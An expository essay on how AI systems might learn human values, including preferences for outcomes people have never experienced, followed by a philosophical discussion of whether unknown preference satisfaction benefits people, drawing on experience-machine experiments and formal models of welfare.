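A learner may be able to infer what someone wants from other things it knows about them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example that he has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, because there has never been one, but would much rather not find one there. Behaviour shows only part of what a person values, so a learner could get that part exactly right and still be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the **value generalisation problem**. The problem grows with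 a machine's power, because a program that picks songs only has to know about music, while a very capable system could bring about outcomes that nobody has faced before.

Spotify uses statistics to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from what they and other people have listened to. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Yet people easily predict preferences without such records. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

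He concludes that many values are instrumental, meaning that people want one thing because they expect it to lead to another. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The simplest version of the impact term can be rearranged as

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big],$$

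where $\neg x$ means that $x$ doesn't happen and $P$ stands for the person's own beliefs. In words, the impact is how much she cares about $x$, multiplied by how much she thinks $o$ raises its chance.

In de Font-Reaulx's example, a woman named Miriam wants a flu vaccination. Suppose that catching flu is 100 units worse for her than staying well, and that vaccination has an intrinsic value of −1 because it makes her arm sore.

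| | Risk of illness without the vaccine | Risk with it | Impact | Value of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam, ordinary flu | 10% | 4% | 6 | 5 |
| Miriam, if she is already immune | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| Miriam, a new disease ten times as bad | 10% | 4% | 60 | 59 |

The last row is a prediction about a disease that doesn't exist. The formula also works backwards, from choices to preferences. If a learner sees Miriam get the vaccine and knows what she believes about the risks, it can infer that flu is at least 17 units worse for her than staying well, because otherwise the sore arm would not have been worth it.

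De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning could wrongly infer that Miriam finds it rewarding to be vaccinated. A machine that made this mistake might vaccinate her when she was already immune. If a designer using his own formula lists both the flu and the working days Miriam would lose to it, the formula counts those days twice, once directly and once as part of what makes flu bad.

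The formula can infer only instrumental values. It takes $r(o)$ as given, and derives the value of other things from outcomes whose value the learner already knows. This works well for scorpions, since nearly everyone wants to be healthy. But if Ruth values her forest for its own sake, the learner needs to find $r$ itself. The same is true of the happiness of strangers. De Font-Reaulx's own list of things people value includes the preservation of the tiger, and many people who want tigers to survive could give no further reason. A learner might guess that someone who is kind to strangers nearby also cares about distant ones. That may be a good guess, but it relies on the kind of statistical pattern that De Font-Reaulx thinks is inadequate for unfamiliar cases, and some people care only about their compatriots.

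### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

In chess, too, a value-learning system could mistake a person's belief for a goal. Suppose a woman compares pairs of short clips from chess games and tends to prefer those in which her side captures the opponent's queen. She may want only to win, and expect the capture to help. The usual reward model adds up the rewards for what happens in each clip, so it would have to treat the capture as good in itself.

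Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add a term for what the viewer expects to happen afterwards. They score a clip that ends in state $s_T$ by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward she attaches to each step and $V$ is her own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards that will follow. Clips that end in the same position show how a learner can separate the two. If two clips reach one position by different routes, and only the first shows the queen's capture, then $V$ is equal for both. A viewer who cares only about winning will be indifferent between them, and the learner can conclude that the capture is worth nothing in itself.

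Marklund and Van Roy prove that if some $r$ and $V$ together account for all of a person's choices between clips, then $r$ alone gives her preferences over complete futures. They assume that a reward function can represent those preferences, and that she compares clips by comparing the futures she imagines will follow, though what she imagines can be badly wrong.

They tested this on a simulated five-by-five grid. Two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one of them mistakenly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and come back in on the opposite side. She therefore rated the other corners highly, because she thought they were only a step or two from the goal. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when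 both clips in a pair ended on the same square. An earlier model scores each move by how far it falls short of the best one available. A learner that used that model and knew the walls were solid could wrongly conclude that the second person valued the other corners in their own right.

The method can find rewards only for things that appear in the clips, so someone has to think of including them. The theorem also requires the person to believe that nothing that happens in a clip permanently affects how the world goes. Suppose Ruth believes that her forest will stand forever if people leave it alone and will never grow back if they cut it down. The theorem then doesn't cover her, although this kind of loss was Krutilla's main concern.

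### Decisions made in doubt

Choices can also show how people value outcomes that never happen, as long as those outcomes were still possible when they chose. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a government deciding which travellers to quarantine during an outbreak. If a perfectly accurate test shows that a traveller is healthy, any government will let them go, and its decision reveals nothing about how it weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, governments with different priorities will decide differently.

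Let $q$ be the probability that a traveller is infected, $c$ the cost of confining someone healthy, and $1-c$ the cost of releasing someone infected. Quarantine has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and release one of $q(1-c)$. Quarantine is therefore at least as good whenever

$$q \ge c.$$

A learner only has to find the probability of infection at which the government starts confining people. If the government starts at 20%, then $c = 0.2$, and the government considers a missed infection four times as bad as a needless quarantine. The learner can discover this even if no infected traveller is ever let through.

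Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions the learner must see is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error it will tolerate and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. When every case is clear, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough. This is surprising because researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer. The result also holds for some imperfect decision makers. For example, an emergency doctor may ignore part of a patient's record when she decides whether to treat the patient for a heart attack. A learner that knows which rules she considers can still recover her $c$ exactly, and under a further condition it can do so without knowing them.

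However, the learner needs the true probabilities, and the government has to judge them correctly. If officials think every traveller is twice as likely to be infected as the data indicate, they will start quarantining at a true probability of 10%. The learner will then wrongly infer that they consider a missed infection nine times as bad as a needless quarantine. The method also works only for outcomes whose probability the chooser can change, so it can't reveal Ruth's preferences about strangers she can't affect.

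### The state people leave the world in

People also leave evidence behind them without making any choice that a machine observes. In a household with an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, somebody has evidently been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use such evidence to fill in what people forget to say. A woman named Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase in its way. The robot considers every history $\tau$ that could have led to the present state $s_0$, and looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make this state most probable:

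$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 50% chance of breaking it each time, so the probability of it surviving would be about 0.001. If she did care, and had a 1% chance of an accident each time, that probability would be 0.90. An intact vase is about 900 times as probable if she cares.

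Shah and colleagues compared the method with three others in small simulated worlds. One followed the instruction literally, another also penalised any change to the world, and the third penalised actions that made some future states harder to reach.

| Task | Instruction only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
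| Do the same around a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train running by using up a battery, with no instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never came near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

On the second task, the robot that penalised change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. In the apple world, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted more. In the battery world, it correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, since one had disappeared, so it did what she wanted partly for the wrong reason.

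The failure with the distant vase is an example of Wentworth's problem. Alice would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her preferences. The robot avoided the vase only when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to step around the vase. Shah and colleagues point out that people also want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it contains oxygen in spite of what people do, so the method would not detect this preference. For the same reason, the survival of a forest that nobody could reach would be no evidence that anyone wanted it to survive.

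These worlds contained one person, and the robot knew exactly how each world worked. Many people shape a real landscape, with unequal power over it, so a dirty river doesn't show that the people who live beside it like it dirty. The learner also has to assume how long people have been acting. If it assumes Alice had a hundred steps and collected only two apples, it concludes that she hardly cares about apples.

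### Asking people what they would pay

If Alice never went near the vase, the robot could ask her about it. Economists do the same for existence value, using a survey method called **contingent valuation**. The survey describes something that no market sells, such as the protection of a wetland, and a way of paying for it, such as a higher tax. It then asks people the most they would pay, or whether they would vote for the plan at a given price. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, companies faced claims for damage to places that most Americans would never visit, and the method became a subject of litigation. *How Much Is God Worth?*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, reports that a panel of leading economists convened by a US government agency accepted existence value in 1993, on condition that it was used with great care.

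The most obvious worry is that people don't have to pay what they say they would. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 28 studies that each used the same method to obtain both hypothetical and real payments. The studies gave 83 ratios of hypothetical to real payments. The average ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, because a few ratios were very high, including one of 25. If Ruth said she would pay $50 to save the forest, dividing by the median would reduce her answer to $37, and dividing by the average would reduce it to $19.

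Other reviews also disagree about how much people overstate what they would pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that they overstate it by a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* puts the average overstatement at only 21%, but for things people are used to buying. Researchers can reduce this bias with "cheap talk", a script that warns people about it before they answer. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) combines 67 studies and finds that such scripts lower stated values by about 20%. With a reduction of that size, people who would have overstated by a factor of two would still overstate by a factor of 1.6.

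A learner can't correct the answers by dividing them all by the same number. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount. In the predictions they emphasise, someone who says $10 would pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 would pay half that. But their simplest model predicts that people already overstate by a factor of 1.84 at about $7, and they acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on the choice of model.

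They also assume that real payments show what a good is worth to people. This is reasonable for strawberries but less so for a forest, because someone who expects others to pay may give less than the forest is worth to her. Part of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay could therefore come from payments that are too low. For pure existence value, researchers often have no reliable payments to compare survey answers with, so the evidence on survey bias comes mostly from goods for which a value-learning system needs surveys less.

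### The same price for 2,000 birds and 200,000

A more troubling finding is that the amount people say they would pay for a benefit can barely change with its size. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets over ponds of waste oil, in which migrating birds were drowning. They told some people that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this **insensitivity to scope**.

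A machine could not easily use these answers to work out what a bird is worth. The first group's answer implies 4 cents a bird, and the last group's implies 0.04 cents. Multiplying the first figure by 200,000 birds gives $8,000 per household, about ninety times what people said they would pay.

People might reasonably value each further bird less than the one before, but $8 seems far too little for the last 198,000. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and that their answer expresses how strongly they feel about that picture. On this view, people do care about the birds, but their answer doesn't measure how much they value saving a particular number of them. Another explanation is that people are paying for the warm glow of supporting a good cause, and would pay about the same for it however many birds were saved.

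Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the survey. It had also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so people who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to give very different answers. The researchers had stopped people in shopping malls instead of interviewing them at length at home. Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting the method, had funded the work. Richard Carson, a leading defender, later reviewed about three dozen surveys that had tested whether people offer more money for a larger benefit, and found that in most of them they did.

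This reply shows that insensitivity isn't universal. But a survey passes such a test if people offer detectably more for the larger amount, so with a large enough sample, a rise from $80 to $88 would pass. To choose between saving 2,000 birds and 200,000, a machine needs an estimate of how much more people care about saving the larger number. Well-designed surveys can show that people care more, but there is less reason to trust them on how much more.

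### Asking about behaviour that a machine makes up

People can also judge hypothetical events without naming a price. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) have a machine invent examples of behaviour and ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Their example is the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train away from several people and towards one. A learner that has seen only cases where one track is empty can't tell whether a person would sacrifice one life for several or refuse to cause a death. It can find out by asking about a case where these two views lead to different choices.

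The machine begins by learning a model of how its world behaves, which gives a probability $p(\tau)$ to any sequence of events $\tau$. It then searches for the sequence that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the answer would be and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the example has to be. The machine uses four versions of $J$, which look for sequences:

- on which several versions of its reward model disagree;
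- that it expects the person to like most, which exposes mistakes that a reward-seeking agent would exploit;
- that it expects the person to like least, so that it can learn about dangers without causing them;
- that differ most from everything the person has already labelled.

In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal near its starting corner. The researchers then moved the agent to the opposite corner, where there was a trap. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour had never encountered the trap in training, and failed 75% of the time. The agent trained on invented behaviour recognised every unsafe position and never entered the trap. The invented examples also led to better driving in a car-racing game.

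Reddy and colleagues used simulated people to give the labels, and these judged imaginary behaviour exactly as they would have judged real behaviour. The results therefore can't show whether hypothetical bias would spoil the method. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the approach with real people in a three-dimensional world. The participants spent 160 hours exploring it safely to provide data for the world model, and 10 hours giving feedback. The resulting agent did its task competently, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an ordinary reinforcement learner. The task was to collect objects, so it involved no difficult moral judgments.

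The machine also can't ask about situations it can't generate. In a test with handwritten digits, the learner had to recognise 0 to 4 although its training environment contained only 5 to 9. It succeeded by generating the missing digits and asking about them, but the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten. To ask Ruth about a new disease, a machine would first need a reasonable model of that disease. The most realistic examples worked best in the racing game, but in the test with the trap the learner had to ask about unrealistic jumps across the map.

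### Short questions and the answers they create

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that people's wants can't be separated from their biases by observing their behaviour alone, so Armstrong's 2019 research agenda looks for preferences in the mental models people use when they think about a situation. A **partial preference** is a comparison, within such a model, between two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes she were rich rather than poor, or avoids an alley for fear of being mugged. Armstrong accepts that treating these comparisons as what people want is a normative assumption.

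At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so a machine has to prompt her for the others. Armstrong's prompts are **one-step hypotheticals**, short questions that call up a single model and disturb her usual state of mind as little as possible. A machine might ask Ruth whether nurses should get the vaccine first if a new disease appeared. It would give less weight to her answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants turned out to be conscious, because her ordinary concepts may not apply there. It would then extend each partial preference to situations she had not pictured, and combine the results into a single utility function by adding them up, weighted by how strongly she holds each preference. It would adjust the weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

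The main objection is that **the question can shape the answer**. Armstrong wants the questions short for this reason, and he would also make sure that the machine gains nothing by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. But short, well-meant questions can still steer people. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. They described the same two options in different ways. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the choice was between 400 people dying for certain and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, only 22% did.

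Armstrong could reply that both answers are real partial preferences, and that a weighted sum will find a compromise between them. But the compromise depends on how many questions of each kind the machine asks, which people's preferences don't determine. Longer questions don't solve this either. People can't value 200,000 birds sensibly without being told what share of the population that is, but each added fact gives the questioner another way to influence them.

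*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, suggests that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step. To interpret Ruth's answer, a machine has to work out which model she had in mind, which already requires a good understanding of how people think. A commenter on the reply argues that the human's part could be easy. The machine would list every reasonable interpretation of a person's statement, invent cases on which the interpretations disagree, and ask about those cases until few interpretations were left, much as Reddy and colleagues propose. The reply's author answers that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree widely about strange ones. People may also contradict themselves because they haven't thought for long enough, or say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image.

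The commenter responds that if nobody's judgment is good enough to guide a machine, nobody can build one properly by any other method. This is a fair reason not to give up on asking people questions, but it doesn't show that their answers are reliable. A machine could treat an answer about a remote situation as weaker evidence than an answer about what to have for dinner.

### What each method can reach

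| Method | What it can reach | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving values from other values (de Font-Reaulx) | Things people want for what they lead to, even if they have never occurred | The learner knows the person's beliefs and what she values for its own sake |
| Comparing clips (Marklund and Van Roy) | The goals behind choices that rest on false beliefs | The clips contain what she cares about, and she thinks that their effects will not last forever |
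| Decisions made in doubt (Laidlaw and Russell) | How bad an outcome would be, even if it never happens | Her decision affects its chances, and the learner knows the probabilities she acts on |
| The state of the world (Shah and colleagues) | Things people protect or build but forget to mention | They could have changed those things, and the learner knows how the world works |
| Surveys about payment (Murphy and colleagues) | Anything a survey can describe, including places people never see | People would pay what they say, and would pay suitably more for more |
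| Invented behaviour (Reddy and colleagues) | Dangerous or unfamiliar situations | The machine can depict them, and people judge them as they would the real thing |
| One-step hypotheticals (Armstrong) | Anything a person can picture | The question finds a preference and doesn't create one |

A learner can use more than one of these. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of evidence, including the state of the world, as choices a person has made from a set of options. A learner could then apply the softmax rule to each piece of evidence and multiply the resulting probabilities. This would work well for Ruth's forest, where her donations and survey answers are likely to be wrong in different ways. It would help much less with what she wants for strangers she will never meet. Her choices are equally probable whatever she wants for them, so observing more choices doesn't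 change the learner's estimate. The learner can rely only on what she says when asked and on its prior assumptions about what people like her tend to want.

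## Whether satisfying a preference counts if the person never finds out

Suppose a machine learns that Ruth wants a distant forest to stay standing, protects it, and never tells her. She has what she wanted, but her life feels no different. Her preference is still satisfied in the sense philosophers use, which Zinke defines in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. In this sense, a person's preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is true. The person need not know that *p* is true, or feel anything about it. If the forest burns down, Ruth's preference is no longer satisfied, even if she believes the forest is still there.

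Harsanyi thought, as Wentworth does, that people want their preferences to be satisfied in this sense, not just to believe that they are. But people can want things that do them no good, so this doesn't settle whether satisfying Ruth's preference makes her life go better if she never finds out. If it doesn't, there is still the question of whether anyone has a reason to respect her preference.

### Four cases

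In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who has a disease thought to be fatal. He sympathises and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later does, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. If every satisfied preference benefits the person who holds it, the recovery made Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. Shelly Kagan gave a starker example, in which he wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is.

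In 1974, Robert Nozick described an experience machine that could make someone feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which the choice is for life and the user forgets having made it. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse. His case is the reverse of Parfit's, in which someone's preference is satisfied without their knowing, because people in the tank wrongly believe they have what they want.

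Kagan described a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Another man's life feels exactly the same to him, but his family's love is real. Many people judge the second life better, which suggests that a betrayal can be bad for someone who never discovers it.

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2006), Brian Tomasik imagines a dying grandfather who tells one person that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If that person says nothing, they will receive part of the money and would give it to important charities. The grandfather trusted them, and now that he is dead he can neither learn what happens nor feel anything about it.

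### When a satisfied preference makes a life go better

Parfit called the view that every satisfied preference benefits its holder the unrestricted theory. The usual objection to it is the stranger on the train, and another is self-sacrifice. Suppose a woman turns a runaway trolley onto herself to save five strangers. She did what she most wanted, so the theory may seem to imply that dying was in her best interest. A defender can answer that the best outcome for her is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated preferences, rather than the one she prefers at that moment, and that her death frustrates almost everything else she wanted.

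Those who think a preference can count even if the person never finds out also have a reply to the case of the stranger, whose recovery Parfit wants but never learns about. People who want something usually also want to know whether it has happened. Suppose Parfit's wish for the recovery has a strength of 10 and his wish to know about it has a strength of 4. The first wish is satisfied and the second is not, so his net gain is 6, and perhaps we mistake this modest gain for none.

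Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, thinks this answer fails because Parfit seems to gain nothing at all. Forrester imagines two duplicates of Parfit in different worlds, who both hope that the number of atoms in their world is prime. The number is prime in only one of the worlds, and neither duplicate finds out. On the defender's account, the duplicate whose hope is fulfilled is better off. Many people will find this hard to believe, but anyone who holds the unrestricted theory already accepts it, so the example is unlikely to change their mind.

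Parfit also described a narrower view, the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life. It therefore excludes preferences about the stranger's recovery and the number of atoms, but events a person never learns about can still matter. In one of Parfit's examples, a man in exile never learns how his children's lives turn out. If they go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, since he wanted to be a good parent.

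Forrester objects with the case of an author under a repressive regime whose greatest wish is for others in his field to read his manuscript. He gives it to a friend, who smuggles it abroad. It succeeds there, but he never finds out. His wish was about his own life and it came true, yet Forrester thinks anyone who denies that Parfit gained from the stranger's recovery should also deny that the author gained. A Success Theorist can reasonably disagree, because the author spent years on the book and its success means those years were not wasted, whereas Parfit did nothing for the stranger.

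It is harder to say which preferences are about one's own life. In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed a strict test, under which a preference counts only if what the person wants could not be true at a given time unless she existed then. This explains why the woman at the trolley made a sacrifice, since the strangers could survive without her. But the author's book could also find readers without him, so Overvold's test would exclude its success, along with anything that happens after a person's death. Any looser test will leave borderline cases, such as a retired teacher's wish that the school where she spent her career should stay open.

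Forrester proposes that a satisfied desire benefits someone only while she is aware that it is satisfied. Awareness here means conscious knowledge, so nobody can be aware of something false. The desire and its object must also exist at the same time. If Parfit had stopped caring about the stranger by the time he heard of the recovery, the news would not benefit him.

Forrester supports the requirement with several cases. In one, twin sisters both want their town to refurbish its park, but only one knows that work has begun, and she seems better off. In a more extreme case, a man has excellent but misleading evidence that nothing he wants has come true, when in fact all of it has. He is miserable every day, and it would be odd to call his life perfect. Forrester adds that people would pay to learn whether their wishes had come true, and would refuse a dollar to forget that they had.

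These cases show that knowing matters, but not that unseen satisfaction is worth nothing. The twin who knows about the park probably also enjoys knowing, and the misled man suffers. Someone who gives weight to both happiness and preference satisfaction can agree that the misled man's life is far from perfect and still think it would be slightly worse if his wishes had also failed. Forrester replies to one version of this idea, the claim that people simply want to know, but a theory that counts happiness separately doesn't depend on that claim.

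The awareness requirement can partly account for the undiscovered betrayal. The businessman's family doesn't love him, so he can't be aware that they do, and he gets no benefit from believing it. But if harms also required awareness, the betrayal would only deprive him of something good, and would not be bad for him in itself.

**Theories that require only belief.** Chris Heathwood has defended the view that people benefit from believing that their desires are satisfied, whether or not the belief is true. Forrester objects that deceiving oneself would then often be the easiest way to improve one's life. Heathwood accepts that life in the experience machine could be good, because he thinks the best version of the desire theory is the same as the best version of **hedonism**, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly.

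| What happens | Unrestricted theory | Own life only | Awareness required | Belief is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers and Parfit never hears | Parfit benefits | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| The author's book succeeds and he never hears | He benefits | He benefits, unless the test is as strict as Overvold's | No benefit | No benefit |
| The businessman wrongly believes that his family loves him | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit | He benefits |
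| The grandson inherits after the grandfather's death | The grandfather benefits | Depends on the test | No benefit | Only while the grandfather lived and expected it |

The last case raises a problem about timing. If the inheritance benefits the grandfather, it must do so at some time, but he no longer exists when the money arrives. A defender can date the benefit to when he was alive and had the wish, because it was already true then that the wish would be fulfilled. This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past, but it does mean that nobody could have known how well his life was going until after it was over.

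### Satisfying preferences by changing them

One can make a preference match the world by changing either the world or the preference, and both count equally as satisfaction under the definition. Zinke thinks changing the preference is sometimes right. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help, encouraging her interest in painting may be the kindest thing you can do.

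But Zinke also describes a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will want it to be even. Unlike the experience machine, this one doesn't give her false beliefs, and everything she wants is really the case. Requiring that she know her preferences are satisfied would not rule the machine out either, since it could limit her new preferences to facts she already knows.

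Zinke suggests a rule that would avoid this result: satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only if they can't be satisfied. Most people would probably accept the rule, but Zinke argues that the value of satisfaction can't justify it. Its appeal seems to come from respect for people's role in forming their own preferences, which a theory that values only the amount of satisfaction doesn't naturally include.

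### Experiments on the experience machine

Philosophers long treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. The argument is that most people refuse to plug in, and that the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. Experimenters have tested both claims.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 chose reality over the machine. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario's assumptions, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

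In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. He told undergraduates that their whole life had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of those told nothing about their real life chose to return to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, a tendency called **status quo bias**.

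Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. Participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) then tested whether people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave their families.

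| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | 24 | 46% |
| Already in the machine, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really a rich artist (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Cosker-Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
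| A new offer of a more enjoyable life in a machine (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
| The same offer, after family and friends have all plugged in (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

Reversing the scenario clearly makes a difference, but less than some summaries imply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% who chose reality in the version where reality is a prison. The version that leaves real life undescribed is a fairer comparison, and there a small majority, 54%, chose to unplug. De Brigard's groups had only 24 people each, so one student choosing differently would have made that 50%. In another version, he added that real life was nothing like the life participants knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

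People may also stay because leaving a lifelong simulation means losing everyone they know. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that it can be rational to hold on to people and places. When he stressed that participants would have to start again in reality, 71% chose to stay. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers takes this possibility seriously and leaves open how much of the effect is bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still favours psychological explanations and adds risk aversion, since plugging in or unplugging means entering an unfamiliar life.

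The results of the Boris experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In Weijers's version, a participant could think that reality is good for Boris and still advise him to choose the machine, because he would enjoy it so much more. When Cosker-Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. This survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. Cosker-Rowland answers that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two boxes.

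This is fairly good evidence that people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much. When happiness is equal, choosing reality takes nothing away from Boris, so even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it in case reality matters too. Critics call this the **freebie problem**.

Weijers concludes from the family experiment that reality matters less to people than Nozick thought, but the result can be read another way. The machine already included improved copies of everyone's favourite people. If more people accept once their real families are out of reach, some of those who refused the first offer probably wanted their real families rather than the copies, which is a preference about more than experience. Some may also have felt a duty to stay, although the survey told them to ignore the effects on others.

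Small changes in the story can also change people's answers considerably. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of people would plug into a machine but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel without hiding the world from them, so it tests a different question. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story that differed in irrelevant details.

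Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested a case of undiscovered betrayal by telling participants about a cheerful man, then telling them that his family and friends secretly despised him. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, reports that the man's cheerfulness dominated participants' ratings of his life both before and after they learned of the deception. The deception affected ratings of whether he had a "good life" or was "doing well" more than ratings of whether he was "happy".

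These experiments are about whether a false belief is as good as a true one, so they don't test Parfit's case of the stranger on the train, which is about whether an event can benefit someone who has no belief about it. Someone who thinks people must be aware of an event to benefit from it can reject the experience machine and still deny that Parfit gained anything. Even if everyone refused to plug in, this would not support the unrestricted theory over the awareness requirement.

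### Two formulas for the same person

Caspar Oesterheld has written both sides of this dispute as formulas, which makes it easier to see what a machine would do under each. Both formulas start from a physical description of the world, in which nobody has marked out which objects are people or what they want. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, pictures the world as a grid of cells that change over time by fixed rules. An agent $a$ is a pattern in some of the cells, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it has a utility function $u$:

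$$P(u \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(a)}.$$

The prior $P(u)$ can favour simple utility functions. The likelihood $P(a \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise $u$ would have chosen the pattern $a$. It is high if the pattern is unusually good at increasing $u$. Nearly everything increases disorder, for example, so an animal's doing so is hardly evidence that it wants to.

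The agent's welfare is then

$$U_a = \sum_u P(u \mid a)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is the entire actual history of the world. This is satisfaction in Zinke's sense, since the agent's beliefs about $h$ don't affect the score. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, published in 2018, replaced the actual value with an expected one:

$$H_a = \sum_u P(u \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[u(h) \mid a].$$

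The expectation is the value one would predict for $u$ from the agent's physical state alone, including the memories in its brain. It is meant to measure how far the agent believes its preferences are fulfilled.

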